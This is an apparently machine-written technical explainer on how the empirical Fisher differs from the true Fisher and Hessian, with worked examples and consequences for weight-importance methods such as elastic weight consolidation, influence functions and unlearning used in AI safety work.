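# How the empirical Fisher distorts safety tools that rely on parameter importance

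## What is the Fisher information, and why is it used to score a model's weights?

A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights. A large language model has billions of them, and none is labelled with its function, but AI safety work often requires knowing what particular weights do. A developer may want to train a model on something new while preserving its refusals of dangerous requests, or to remove its knowledge of a hazardous subject. An investigator may want to trace a troubling answer to the training documents that led to it. These tasks all require a measure of how much the model's behaviour would change if its weights changed slightly.

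The Fisher information, a quantity from statistics, is a standard measure of a weight's importance. For a network with n weights, it is an n × n matrix whose diagonal has one number per weight, which practitioners treat as that weight's importance score. Most code instead computes the empirical Fisher, a matrix with a confusingly similar name and almost the same formula that takes less compute.

### From the loss to its curvature

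Suppose a network with weights θ reads an input x and assigns a probability p(y | x, θ) to every possible label y. In an image classifier the label is a class, and in a language model it is the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The log-likelihood of an example is log p(y | x, θ), which is zero when the network gives the label probability 1 and falls without limit as that probability approaches zero. Training minimises the average negative log-likelihood over N examples. For classifiers this is the cross-entropy loss. In regression, it is equivalent to minimising squared error if p is a normal distribution with fixed variance centred on the prediction.

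The gradient is the list of slopes, one per weight. Let g(x, y) stand for the gradient of log p(y | x, θ). The slope of the loss might look like a natural importance score, but training drives the average slope towards zero for every weight, so at the end it hardly separates one weight from another. Curvature still does. It measures how fast the loss climbs as a weight leaves its trained value, and the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, records it exactly:

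H = (1/N) Σₙ ∇²[ −log p(yₙ | xₙ, θ) ]

Near a minimum, a small change d in the weights raises the loss by about ½ dᵀHd, which is half the sum of dᵢHᵢⱼdⱼ over all pairs of weights i and j.

The Hessian has two sources. The network turns weights into outputs (in a classifier, raw scores before their conversion to probabilities), and the loss turns outputs into a single number. Both steps can bend. The generalised Gauss-Newton matrix, or GGN, keeps only the bending in the loss:

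G = (1/N) Σₙ JₙᵀCₙJₙ

Here Jₙ holds the first derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, and Cₙ the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. The part of the Hessian that the GGN omits is multiplied by the residual, the gap between prediction and label, so the GGN approaches the Hessian as the network fits its data more closely. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (Martens, 2014) also lists as a practical advantage that the GGN, unlike the Hessian, never has negative curvature when the loss is convex. A negative importance score would be hard to interpret.

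### What the true Fisher measures

The true Fisher comes from a different starting point, the model's own uncertainty:

F = (1/N) Σₙ E[ g(xₙ, y) g(xₙ, y)ᵀ ], with y drawn from p(y | xₙ, θ)

To compute the Fisher information matrix, we take an input from the data, sample a label for it from the model, and compute the gradient of that label's log-likelihood. We then multiply the gradient by its own transpose to form a matrix, and average over labels and inputs. The diagonal entry Fᵢᵢ is the average squared derivative with respect to weight i. Some papers sum over examples instead of averaging, which changes only the scale.

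The reason to care about this average lies in the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For distributions p and q it is the sum over labels of p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)), and it is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. Compare the model's predictions before and after a change d in the weights. At d = 0 the divergence is zero, and it can never go below zero, so it has no slope there and its first non-vanishing term is quadratic. The matrix in that term is the Fisher:

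KL(before ‖ after) ≈ ½ dᵀFd

The left side is an average over the inputs, and the error is of third order in d. Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025) use this expansion to motivate the matrix in *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch*, and Martens adds that swapping the two distributions doesn't change the result to second order. If only weight i moves, by a small amount dᵢ, the output distribution shifts by about ½ Fᵢᵢdᵢ², which is the argument for using the diagonal to measure importance. In *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, van de Ven (2025) makes the same argument for using the diagonal to decide which weights a network should avoid changing when it learns a new task.

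The true Fisher, F, does not depend on the labels in the data, so two data sets with the same inputs and opposite labels have the same F at the same weights. A developer who wants to find the weights behind refusals therefore selects the behaviour by choosing the inputs, such as a set of harmful requests. F then measures how sensitive the probabilities of all the model's possible replies, both good and bad, are to changes in the weights.

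It is less obvious why an average of squared slopes should have anything to do with second derivatives. The link is a short identity. Differentiating log p twice gives

∇² log p = (∇²p)/p − g gᵀ

Averaging over labels that follow p turns the first term on the right into the sum of ∇²p over all labels, which is the second derivative of the total probability. That total is always 1, so its second derivative is zero, and the average of g gᵀ equals the average of −∇² log p. F is therefore the average Hessian of the loss when the labels are drawn from the model's own predictions.

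For squared error and cross-entropy, the true Fisher equals the GGN, because the matrix Cₙ in the GGN does not depend on the label and so averaging over labels leaves it unchanged. Martens proves this equality for a wider class, the exponential-family distributions whose natural parameters are the network's outputs. A classifier meets this condition when the softmax, the step that converts raw scores into probabilities, is treated as part of the loss. The equality can fail outside this class. For example, a network that predicts both a mean and a log-variance has a loss that is not convex in its outputs, so the usual GGN does not exist, but the Fisher still does.

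### One substitution

The empirical Fisher changes one thing. The label comes from the data set:

F̃ = (1/N) Σₙ g(xₙ, yₙ) g(xₙ, yₙ)ᵀ

The empirical Fisher takes little extra computation, since training already computes gradients for these labels. *Complete-SVD* (2026), a paper on compressing language models, also defends it on the grounds that the correct label matters most for the loss. F̃ is not a Monte Carlo estimate of F, although its formula resembles one, with one observed label in place of an average over many. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) explains that the label yₙ is not drawn from the model's predictions. For the same reason, the term (∇²p)/p no longer has to average to zero, so the cancellation in the identity above is no longer guaranteed.

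The empirical Fisher can differ greatly from the true Fisher even in a model with one weight. Suppose that weight is the raw score for "yes" against "no", and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9. The slope of the log-likelihood is 0.1 if the label is "yes" and −0.9 if it is "no". The true Fisher is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09, and the Hessian and the GGN are also 0.09 for either label. The empirical Fisher is 0.01 for an example labelled "yes" and 0.81 for one labelled "no". Raising the weight by 0.1 produces a KL divergence of 0.00044 between the old and new predictions. The estimate from the true Fisher is 0.00045, while the estimate from the empirical Fisher is 0.00005 or 0.004 depending on the label, even though the label doesn't affect how far the predictions move. Over many such examples, the errors would cancel if nine in ten were labelled "yes", that is, if the model's probabilities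 matched the label frequencies in the data.

In a language model, the label can be a single token or a whole response. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which traces grammatical knowledge to training sentences, uses single tokens. The empirical Fisher takes the next token from the corpus, while the true Fisher samples it from the model. *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher* (2026) treats a whole response as the label, so the model writes every token, including the earlier ones that each later prediction depends on. The token-level true Fisher and this whole-response version both draw labels from the model, but they average over different text and may rank the weights differently.

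### One name for several matrices

Statisticians use "empirical Fisher" for a Fisher information computed over the observed inputs, whereas machine-learning researchers have come to use it for one that also takes its labels from the data. Kunstner and colleagues describe this difference in usage.

| Inputs from | Labels from | Name in statistics | Name in machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| the true input distribution | the model | Fisher | – |
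| the data set | the model | empirical Fisher | Fisher |
| the data set | the data set | – | empirical Fisher |

So a statistician's "empirical Fisher" is the matrix F above, the one with the KL meaning, and a machine-learning paper's "empirical Fisher" is F̃.

Machine learning papers also use the name inconsistently. Martens complains that authors often call F̃ "the Fisher", or even the Gauss-Newton matrix. *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) still defines "the Fisher Information Matrix" with both inputs and labels from the data distribution. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) calls the same kind of matrix the "data Fisher", which is clearer. Kunstner and colleagues also point to methods whose inventors specified the Fisher but which others later re-implemented with the empirical version. The name in a paper or code library is therefore weak evidence of which matrix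 it computes, but the line that produces y is conclusive.

### Making the matrix small enough to store

A model with a billion weights would need a Fisher with 10¹⁸ entries, so every practical method keeps only part of the matrix.

The diagonal form keeps one number per weight and discards all interactions between weights, so it can mislead even when every entry is exact. If the output depends only on the sum of two weights, raising one and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the output unchanged, but under the diagonal form both changes add to the estimated damage.

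A block-diagonal form keeps the interactions between weights in the same layer and drops those between layers. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block still has 10¹² entries.

*Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (Martens and Grosse, 2015) describes K-FAC, which compresses each block into two small matrices. A layer's gradient is the product of two vectors, the layer's input h and the gradient δ that flows back to its output. The exact block averages products of the entries of hhᵀ and δδᵀ. K-FAC averages hhᵀ and δδᵀ separately, as A and B, and takes their Kronecker product A ⊗ B, the matrix of all products of an entry of A with an entry of B. In the example above, A and B have a million entries each. Inverting the large matrix then requires inverting only A and B. Martens and Grosse say the approximation is unlikely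 to become exact under any realistic assumptions, though in a small digit classifier it reproduced the coarse structure of the exact Fisher.

EK-FAC recovers some of the accuracy that K-FAC loses. It keeps K-FAC's directions (eigenvectors) but measures the average squared gradient along each one directly, where K-FAC multiplies an eigenvalue of A by an eigenvalue of B. George, Laurent and colleagues (2018) prove in *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis* that EK-FAC's matrix is always at least as close to the target matrix as K-FAC's, as measured by the summed squared error of the entries. They also warn that a better approximation of the matrix does not guarantee a better answer after inversion.

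None of these forms specifies where the labels come from. George and colleagues state that their derivation holds for any label distribution, and *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* uses EK-FAC with the empirical Fisher. A description such as "EK-FAC curvature" therefore doesn't specify which matrix the method approximates.

### Multiplying, inverting and comparing

What an error in the matrix does depends on the operation that follows.

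Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a method for reducing forgetting, multiplies each weight's squared change by its Fisher entry, adding (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ,old)² to the loss on a new task. An entry that is ten times too small therefore gives its weight a tenth of the intended protection. Adjusting the strength setting λ can compensate for an error that scales every entry by the same factor.

Influence functions estimate how a training example affects a test example by multiplying the two examples' gradients with the inverse of the curvature matrix between them. The inverse is largest in the flattest directions, so underestimating the curvature there distorts the estimate most. Practitioners limit this distortion with damping, which adds a constant to the matrix's diagonal before inverting it. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applied EK-FAC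 to models with up to tens of billions of weights and set the constant to a tenth of each layer's mean eigenvalue.

TRAK, a data-attribution method for larger models, also inverts a matrix, after compressing the gradients with random projections. *Generalized Group Data Attribution* (Ley, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) shows that this matrix amounts to an empirical Fisher, although TRAK's inventors presented it as a Gauss-Newton approximation.

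Studies of safety training use the Fisher information to make comparisons. For example, *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) predicts which fine-tuning tasks will damage a model's alignment by measuring how much each task overlaps with the directions to which alignment is most sensitive. An error that rotates those directions can change the prediction, even where a uniform change of scale would not.

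Selective synaptic dampening, an unlearning method, also compares scores for each weight. It shrinks the weights that score higher on the data to be forgotten than on the rest of the data. An error common to both scores cancels, but one that inflates only one of them changes which weights the method alters.

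## When does the empirical Fisher depart from the true Fisher and from curvature?

The empirical Fisher squares the gradient computed with the label in the data, and that gradient grows with the residual. Its entries are therefore tiny where the model fits a label closely and large where the model is badly wrong, regardless of the curvature. Most of the differences between the empirical and the true Fisher follow from this, and regression is the simplest example.

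### Squared error

Suppose a network predicts a number f(x, θ), and training minimises half the squared error, so that p has a variance of 1. Let rₙ = f(xₙ, θ) − yₙ be the residual, and let ∇fₙ hold the slopes of the prediction with respect to the weights. The gradient of the log-likelihood is then −rₙ∇fₙ, and the three matrices that Kunstner and colleagues compare are, as averages,

F̃ = (1/N) Σₙ rₙ² ∇fₙ∇fₙᵀ

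F = (1/N) Σₙ ∇fₙ∇fₙᵀ

H = F + (1/N) Σₙ rₙ ∇²fₙ

The empirical Fisher F̃ is the true Fisher with each example weighted by its squared residual. If the model misses one example by 2 and another by 0.1, the first counts 400 times as much as the second, even if both predictions respond to the model's parameters in the same way.

As the residuals shrink, F approaches the Hessian H, while F̃ goes to zero. Kunstner and colleagues bound the gap between F and H by the total size of the residuals times a constant for how sharply the network's outputs can bend. When the network fits the data perfectly, F̃ gives every weight an importance of zero, which is a problem because developers usually want importance scores for well-trained networks.

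Martens gives a minimal example with one weight θ, which is itself the prediction, and one data point with the label 0. The loss is ½θ², a parabola whose curvature is 1 everywhere. The true Fisher is also 1, but the empirical Fisher is θ². An optimiser that divides the gradient θ by the true Fisher can reach the minimum in a single step. If it divides by the empirical Fisher, the step is 1/θ, so it overshoots further as it gets closer to the minimum. The step is 10 when θ is 0.1 and 100 when θ is 0.01.

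### Confidence in a two-class model

Classification differs from regression in one respect that matters for safety work: the true Fisher also depends on how confident the model is.

The one-weight classifier from the earlier example can be extended so that its raw score is the weight times an input. If it gives one answer probability p, the squared slope of the log-likelihood is (1 − p)² times the squared input when the label matches that answer, and p² times the squared input when it doesn't. With an input of 1, weighting the two cases by the model's own probabilities gives a true Fisher of p(1 − p), which is also the Hessian. If the label in the data always matches the model's preferred answer, the empirical Fisher is only (1 − p)². At p = 0.99, the true Fisher is 0.0099 and the empirical Fisher is 0.0001, which is 99 times too small.

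Labels do not always agree, so let q be the share that do. The empirical Fisher is then q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², and subtracting p(1 − p) leaves

F̃ − F = (p − q)(2p − 1)

When p is above 0.5, the empirical Fisher is smaller than the true Fisher if the model is right more often than its stated probability, and larger if it is right less often. The two matrices agree when p = q, meaning the model's confidence matches its accuracy, and when p = 0.5, where the slope has the same size for either label.

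| Model's probability p | Share of labels that agree, q | True Fisher | Empirical Fisher | Empirical ÷ true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | any | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 100% | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 90% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 100% | 0.0099 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.0099 | 0.098 | 9.9 |

The two rows for p = 0.99 could describe one model on two data sets. Every label matches the model's prediction on training examples it has memorised, but perhaps nine in ten do on fresh examples of the same kind. The empirical Fisher is almost a thousand times larger on the fresh examples, while the true Fisher is the same because the model's predictions have not changed.

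*Complete-SVD* defends the empirical Fisher, which replaces the model's whole distribution with a point mass on the correct label. The example also weakens this defence, because the correct label contributes least to the Fisher, though it may matter most for the loss. At p = 0.99, the correct label contributes 0.99 × 0.0001 to the average and the wrong label contributes 0.01 × 0.98, which is 99% of the total. In a two-class model the wrong label's share is always exactly p, so the point mass discards more of the Fisher as the model becomes more confident.

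Because the error depends on the model's confidence, it can change how the weights rank by importance. Suppose weight A has a squared input of 20 and acts on examples where the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.99. Weight B has a squared input of 1 and acts on the same number of examples, but with a probability of 0.9. All the labels are right.

| | Squared input | p | True Fisher | Empirical Fisher |
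|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight A | 20 | 0.99 | 0.198 | 0.002 |
| Weight B | 1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

A is about twice as important as B under the true Fisher, but only a fifth as important under the empirical Fisher. A penalty such as elastic weight consolidation, if it used the empirical Fisher, would hold B in place and leave A nearly free to move. No single setting of the penalty's strength can correct the reversed ranking.

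Switching to the true Fisher reduces the effect of confidence but does not remove it. When all labels are right, raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the empirical Fisher by a factor of 100 and the true Fisher by a factor of 9. Near certainty, the true Fisher shrinks in proportion to 1 − p and the empirical Fisher in proportion to (1 − p)². Both matrices therefore give a low score to a refusal that the model gives with near certainty.

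The true Fisher's low importance score is correct only for small changes. A small change in the raw score hardly moves a probability of 0.99, but lowering the raw score by 4.6 takes the probability to 0.5. The actual KL divergence is then 0.64, while the quadratic estimate is 0.10 with the true Fisher and 0.001 with the empirical Fisher. So the true Fisher understates the damage of this large change about sixfold, and the empirical Fisher about six-hundredfold.

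### Is the empirical Fisher a Gauss-Newton matrix in its own right?

The empirical Fisher could still be justified, even if it doesn't approximate the true Fisher, if it is a legitimate approximation to the Hessian. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal, 2016) gives a standard derivation that appears to show that it is.

The generalised Gauss-Newton matrix (GGN) usually keeps the curvature of the loss and treats the network as linear in its parameters, but its definition allows other splits into an outer function, whose curvature is kept, and an inner function, which is linearised. Let the inner function be b, the probability that the model gives to the label in the data, and let the outer function be −log b. The second derivative of −log b with respect to b is 1/b², so the GGN is the average of ∇b∇bᵀ/b² over the data. Since ∇b/b is the gradient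 of log b, this GGN equals the empirical Fisher.

The algebra is right, and Kunstner and colleagues accept it, but they object that this split loses the property that makes a Gauss-Newton matrix useful. Any such matrix omits the inner function's curvature multiplied by the outer function's slope. With the usual split, that slope is the residual, so the omitted part shrinks as the model fits the data better. With this split, the slope is −1/b, the derivative of −log b. Since b is a probability, the slope's magnitude is always at least 1, so the omitted part need not shrink as the fit improves.

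In the two-class example with the label always right, the full curvature p(1 − p) is the sum of (1 − p)², which the empirical Fisher keeps, and (1 − p)(2p − 1), which it omits. At p = 0.99 these terms are 0.0001 and 0.0098, so the empirical Fisher omits about 99% of the curvature. The omitted share rises as the fit improves.

Kunstner and colleagues also show that the bare definition guarantees little. If the inner function is just the weights and the outer function is everything else, the "approximation" is the full Hessian. They propose to tighten the definition by requiring that, for each data point separately, the outer function's slope can reach zero at some attainable value of the inner function. Read strictly, this would also exclude the ordinary cross-entropy split, since no finite score gives a label a probability of exactly 1. Requiring only that the slope can come arbitrarily close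 to zero would capture their intent, and the slope −1/b would still fail that test.

A programmer can choose the split without noticing. Martens points out that the softmax is usually treated as part of the network, so the loss receives probabilities. He cites Schraudolph, who introduced the GGN, as recommending that the softmax go into the loss instead, and adds that the resulting matrix is "slightly closer" to the Hessian. But when each example has one correct label, leaving the softmax in the network gives exactly the split above, so code that computes the GGN this way returns the empirical Fisher. At p = 0.99, the empirical Fisher differs from the GGN with the softmax in the loss by much more than "slightly" suggests.

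Bottou and colleagues note that their matrix would equal the Hessian if they averaged over the model's distribution instead of the sample.

### Two conditions for agreement at a minimum

The other common defence is that the difference between the empirical and true Fisher disappears once training has finished, because a trained model fits its data well. This holds if the model's probabilities equal the real label probabilities. The labels in the data are then equivalent to draws from the model, so averaging over enough of them gives the true Fisher, and both matrices approach the Hessian.

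Kunstner and colleagues spell out what this requires:

- Some setting of the weights must reproduce the true distribution of labels given inputs. Statisticians call a model that cannot do this misspecified.
- There must be enough data, relative to the model's capacity, for training to find that setting.

Neither being near a minimum of the loss nor having high accuracy guarantees that the empirical Fisher matches the true Fisher or the curvature. One experiment tested this for accuracy by fitting logistic regression to 1,000 points from two clouds, one per class. Logistic regression implicitly assumes that both clouds have the same shape. When they did, the empirical Fisher closely matched the true Fisher at the minimum, although the classifier was right only 73% of the time because the clouds overlapped. In a second test, one cloud had three times the variance of the other, and in a third,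 the clouds were tilted in opposite directions. Accuracy was at least 85% in both, but the empirical Fisher did not match the true Fisher at the minimum. High accuracy doesn't guarantee a match because accuracy depends only on which class gets the higher probability, while the match depends on the probabilities themselves.

They repeat the test with linear regression, where the empirical Fisher's error is easy to calculate. The inputs have mean 0 and variance 1, and the labels follow y = x + ½x² plus noise of variance 1. A straight line cannot represent the curved term, so the best line leaves large residuals at extreme inputs. With unlimited data, the true Fisher gives the slope and the intercept a score of 1 each, while the empirical Fisher gives the slope 3.5 and the intercept 1.5, so collecting more data would not remove the error.

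*On the interplay between noise and curvature and its effect on optimization* (Thomas, Pedregosa and colleagues, 2020) gives an even simpler example, in which the mean of some vectors is estimated by minimising squared error. The Hessian and the true Fisher are both the identity matrix, so every coordinate matters equally. The empirical Fisher at the minimum is the covariance matrix of the data. If one coordinate has a variance of 100 and another a variance of 0.01, their scores differ by a factor of 10,000, though the loss curves equally in both directions. The empirical and true Fisher differ here because the model assumes the wrong amount of noise. Thomas and colleagues conclude that the empirical Fisher measures noise in the gradients, and they decline to call it a Fisher matrix.

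They also describe a case where the error is harmless. In linear regression with a correct mean and constant noise variance, the empirical Fisher at the true solution is a constant multiple of the Hessian, so all rankings and directions are preserved and only the scale is wrong.

A deep network is flexible enough to represent almost any distribution, so it seems to avoid misspecification, but the same flexibility tends to break the condition about data. Suppose that each input occurs once in the training set and that a tenth of the labels are random errors. The true probability of the usual label is about 0.9, but a network with enough capacity can lower its loss by giving every training label, right or wrong, a probability close to 1. Each example's gradient then approaches zero, and so does the empirical Fisher. Kunstner and colleagues argue that the Hessian will generally stay above zero.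 This is clearly true for squared error. For cross-entropy, the true Fisher and the Hessian also shrink as the probabilities approach 1, so the problem there is the ratio of the empirical Fisher to the other two matrices.

A language model probably comes closer to meeting this condition on its pretraining text than on a small fine-tuning set that it has been trained on repeatedly. It sees much of the pretraining text only once or a few times and can memorise only a fraction of it.

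Wrong labels have the opposite effect before the network has memorised them, because their residuals are then the largest in the data. In *Fisher Rank Inflation*, Bathula and Joshi (2026) tracked this effect in image classifiers as they trained on data with deliberately corrupted labels. They computed each example's last-layer gradient, which is the residual multiplied by the layer's input features, and subtracted the mean gradient. They then used these centred gradients to build a matrix closely related to the empirical Fisher and measured its effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions that carry most of its weight.

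The effective rank rose while the network was memorising the bad labels and collapsed afterwards. Its peak averaged 29 with clean labels and 97 with 60% of the labels corrupted. At the peak, corrupted examples made up 69% to 96% of the 100 examples that contributed most to the effective rank, depending on the network and data set. An empirical Fisher computed mid-training may therefore mostly reflect the labelling errors, while one computed at the end may barely reflect them.

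Thomas and colleagues show that the squared difference between the true and empirical Fisher is at most a constant times the chi-squared divergence between the real distribution and the model's. That divergence adds up the squared differences in probability, each divided by the model's probability. One outcome that occurs despite having almost no probability under the model can therefore make the divergence enormous, even when the average loss is low. The bound also limits only the absolute difference, so importance scores can have a large relative error even when the bound is small. At p = 0.99 with all labels right, the absolute difference is only 0.0098, but that is 99% of the true Fisher.

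### Directions, inverses and rank

Methods that invert the empirical Fisher depend on its directions as well as the size of its individual entries. It overweights badly fitted examples, so its inverse favours well-fitted ones.

*An Improved Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) shows how using the empirical Fisher affects training. Multiplying the gradient of the loss by the inverse of the true Fisher gives the natural gradient, a direction that accounts for curvature. If the empirical Fisher is used instead, with almost no damping, the step targets the same reduction in loss on every example in the batch. An example whose loss is already close to zero must then improve by as much as one that the model gets badly wrong. Because its gradient is tiny, this requires a large change in the weights.

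Kunstner and colleagues measured how far the empirical Fisher can turn a step away from the natural gradient. On a regression problem with Boston house prices, the two directions were at times almost opposite. Both still lead downhill, because a positive-definite matrix turns a gradient by less than 90 degrees, but they lie on different sides of the gradient. On a1a, a standard classification data set, the two directions agreed well. On a breast-cancer data set, the empirical Fisher gave the right direction but a poor step size.

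The starting point explains part of this variation. Both classification runs began with all weights at zero, where every predicted probability is one half and the two matrices are equal. On the Boston data, the methods also behaved similarly when the run began close to the minimum.

These are small linear models, but the problem also appears in larger networks. Wu and colleagues tested 15 setups, mostly fine-tuning the language model T5 or a vision transformer, which is an image model. With near-zero damping, the step from the empirical Fisher usually matched the natural gradient less closely than the plain gradient did. A Fisher estimate that used labels sampled from the model did better than the empirical Fisher for most of training. When they trained the image model with each method, test accuracy was 31.0% with the empirical Fisher, 92.8% with sampled labels and 91.3% with plain gradient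 descent.

Careful damping narrowed the gap considerably, but the best amount of damping varied between tasks and during training. Practical optimisers built on the empirical Fisher use such corrections and often work well, possibly for reasons that have little to do with curvature.

Wu and colleagues propose dividing each example's contribution to the empirical Fisher by the squared size of its gradient at the network's outputs. This removes the weighting by residual, so it also tests whether that weighting causes the distortion. For a regression model with a single output, the corrected version equals the Gauss-Newton matrix exactly. In their experiments, it matched the natural gradient better than either the empirical Fisher or the sampled estimate for most of training. In the two-class example, the correction would remove the factor for confidence and score each weight by its squared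 input alone. Weight A would again score higher than B, but by 20 to 1 instead of the true ratio of 2.2 to 1.

Even with perfect weighting, the empirical Fisher would miss many directions. It is a sum of N matrices, each made from a single gradient vector, so its rank is at most N. With a thousand examples and a billion weights, it assigns zero importance to movement in at least 999,999,000 independent directions. Martens notes that the true Fisher's rank is limited to N times the rank of the Fisher matrix at the network's output. For a classifier with C classes, this limit is N(C − 1), because each input contributes a gradient for every possible label.

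Because the empirical Fisher uses only the labels in the data, it can miss a shift in probability between two answers that are both absent from the data. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 to three classes for a single input, and the label is the first class. The gradient of the label's log-probability with respect to the three raw scores is (0.5, −0.25, −0.25). Raising the second score a little and lowering the third by the same amount moves probability from the third class to the second and, to first order, leaves the first class unchanged. This change is at right angles to the gradient, so the empirical Fisher assigns it a penalty of zero. The true Fisher assigns it a positive penalty because the model's predictions have shifted.

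The same rank limit applies to any single run of an estimate that samples one label per input, because that estimate is also a sum of N single-gradient matrices. However, different draws cover different directions, and their average is the true Fisher. The limit has little effect on diagonal importance scores, since even a rank-one matrix can have a positive number in every diagonal entry. It does matter for inverses, where the missing directions would receive infinite weight without damping, and for studies that compare a model's most sensitive directions.

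### How far apart are they in trained networks?

In theory, the errors can be arbitrarily large, but they may not be large in a given network. *WoodFisher* (2020), a method for compressing networks, uses the empirical Fisher to approximate the Hessian. To support this, the paper shows pictures of the two matrices for the later layers of a small image classifier, and they look much alike. This visual similarity is weak evidence about ratios of scores, but it does suggest that the two matrices have their large entries in similar places.

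Thomas and colleagues made more informative measurements. They shrank images to 7 × 7 grey pixels so they could compute all three matrices exactly, then trained five small architectures on three data sets. The true and empirical Fisher eventually coincided on the training data for some models, but others still had a large gap at a low training loss. A low training loss therefore does not reliably indicate that the two matrices agree.

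Comparing direction separately from scale showed closer agreement between the matrices. Early in training the Hessian aligned with neither of the other two, but all three soon reached a very high cosine similarity. The true Fisher and the Hessian were also close in scale, while the empirical Fisher was larger. In the two-class formula, a value that is too large indicates a model that is more confident than it is accurate. For these networks, then, the empirical Fisher was roughly a constant multiple of the other two matrices. This is the best evidence in its favour, and it limits how much one can conclude from the counterexamples.

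*Affect and Effect* (2026), a study of networks that classify emotions from brain recordings, also found that the empirical Fisher converged to the true Fisher as the sample grew, and about 500 examples were enough. Sample size alone cannot explain this, since no amount of data makes the two agree in the mean-estimation example. The networks' probabilities must also have been reasonably close to the label frequencies. The recordings may have been so noisy that the predictions stayed near uniform, where it makes little difference whether labels are observed or sampled from the model. The study also found that the true Fisher could be a poor proxy for the Hessian, which it attributes to noise and misspecification.

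Two matrices can also have a high cosine similarity yet differ in most directions, because the largest eigenvalues dominate the measure. Suppose two matrices share one direction with an eigenvalue of 100, and each has 99 other directions with an eigenvalue of 1, none of them in common. Their cosine similarity is still 0.99.

In *Rethinking Bregman Divergences in Kronecker-Factored Optimizers*, Liu, Zhou and Zhao (2026) trained a small transformer to classify the sentiment of sentences. They compared the Hessian with the second moment of the gradients, measuring the overlap separately for strong and weak directions. An overlap of 1 would mean that the subspaces from the two matrices are identical. The overlap was between 0.75 and 0.90 for the five strongest directions and about 0.1 for the directions ranked 180 to 200.

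A method that uses only a model's few most sensitive directions may therefore lose little by taking its labels from the data. Influence functions are at greater risk because they use an inverse that gives the most weight to the least sensitive directions, where Liu and colleagues found almost no agreement.

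## How is the Fisher estimated in practice, and why do crude estimates often work?

The true Fisher requires a gradient for every possible label of every input, so developers save time by using fewer inputs, labels or gradients, each of which introduces its own error. Most importance scores use only the diagonal, so the formulas below are for one diagonal entry, where gᵢ(x, y) is the derivative of log p(y | x, θ) with respect to weight i.

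### Exact sums, sampled labels and given labels

For a classifier with C classes, the exact entry for a set of N inputs is

Fᵢᵢ = (1/N) Σₙ Σₖ p(k | xₙ, θ) gᵢ(xₙ, k)²

where k runs over the classes. This takes N × C gradients, which is affordable for two classes or ten. In a language model every token in the vocabulary is a class, and Wu and colleagues put the number of passes through the model above 10,000 in their language-model experiments.

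One way to reduce the computation is to calculate the same sum for only a random subset of the inputs. The estimate stays unbiased, and its only error comes from which inputs are drawn.

Another is to draw a single label ŷₙ for each input from the model's predictions:

Fᵢᵢ ≈ (1/N) Σₙ gᵢ(xₙ, ŷₙ)²

This sampled-label Fisher needs one gradient per input, however many classes there are. It is also unbiased, but the random labels add noise.

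Replacing ŷₙ with the label in the data gives the empirical Fisher, which also needs one gradient per input but is biased.

van de Ven timed these estimators on small image classifiers that learned five two-class tasks in turn, with elastic weight consolidation (EWC) to limit forgetting. The times below are for the whole of training, in seconds.

| Estimator | Gradients needed | Split MNIST (digits) | Split CIFAR-10 (photographs) |
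|---|---|---|---|
| No Fisher or penalty | 0 | 53 | 627 |
| Exact, all inputs | N × C | 121 | 972 |
| Exact, 500 inputs | 500 × C | 58 | 668 |
| Sampled labels | N | 101 | 817 |
| Given labels | N | 100 | 817 |
| Squared mini-batch gradients | N/128 | 58 | 667 |

Sampling a label from the model's predicted probabilities took practically no longer than using the given label, because the forward pass computes those probabilities either way and both methods need one backward pass.

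Wu and colleagues nevertheless say the sampled version takes nearly twice as much computation. They are considering optimisers, which already compute gradients for the given labels, so sampling adds a second backward pass at every step. A developer who scores the weights once, after training, has no such gradients to reuse. The empirical Fisher therefore saves computation mainly in optimisers. Sampling also works on unlabelled inputs, as *WoodFisher* points out.

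### Squared mini-batch gradients

The last row of the table shows a cruder version of the empirical Fisher. PyTorch, the most common software for training networks, adds up the gradients in a mini-batch and returns only the total, so squaring each example's gradient separately requires processing examples one at a time, which is slow. Many programmers square the total instead. van de Ven found this shortcut in two popular continual-learning libraries, Avalanche and PyCIL, and thinks it is probably the most common version in continual learning.

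The resulting error is easy to calculate. Take b independent examples and let g₁, …, g_b be their slopes for one weight, with mean μ and mean square m. The empirical Fisher's entry is m. Squaring the sum produces b squared terms, which average m, and b(b − 1) cross terms, which average μ² because the examples are independent:

E[(g₁ + … + g_b)²] = b·m + b(b − 1)·μ²

Near a minimum of the loss, μ is close to zero, so the result is about b times too large. If the code averages the gradients over the batch before squaring, the result is divided by b², which makes it about b times too small. With a batch size of 128, either error is about two orders of magnitude. The formula in van de Ven's paper sums the gradients, but the penalty had to be much stronger in the experiments with the batch estimate than with the exact Fisher, which suggests that the code averaged them.

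A uniform factor of b doesn't change the ranking of the weights, but the μ² term can. Suppose two weights both have m = 1, one with μ = 0 and the other with μ = 0.1. With a batch of 128, the expected squared sums are 128 and 291, so the second weight looks more than twice as important. This distortion can easily arise in safety work. A chat model may be near a minimum for its training data but not for a new set of harmful requests and refusals that a developer has written to find the relevant weights.

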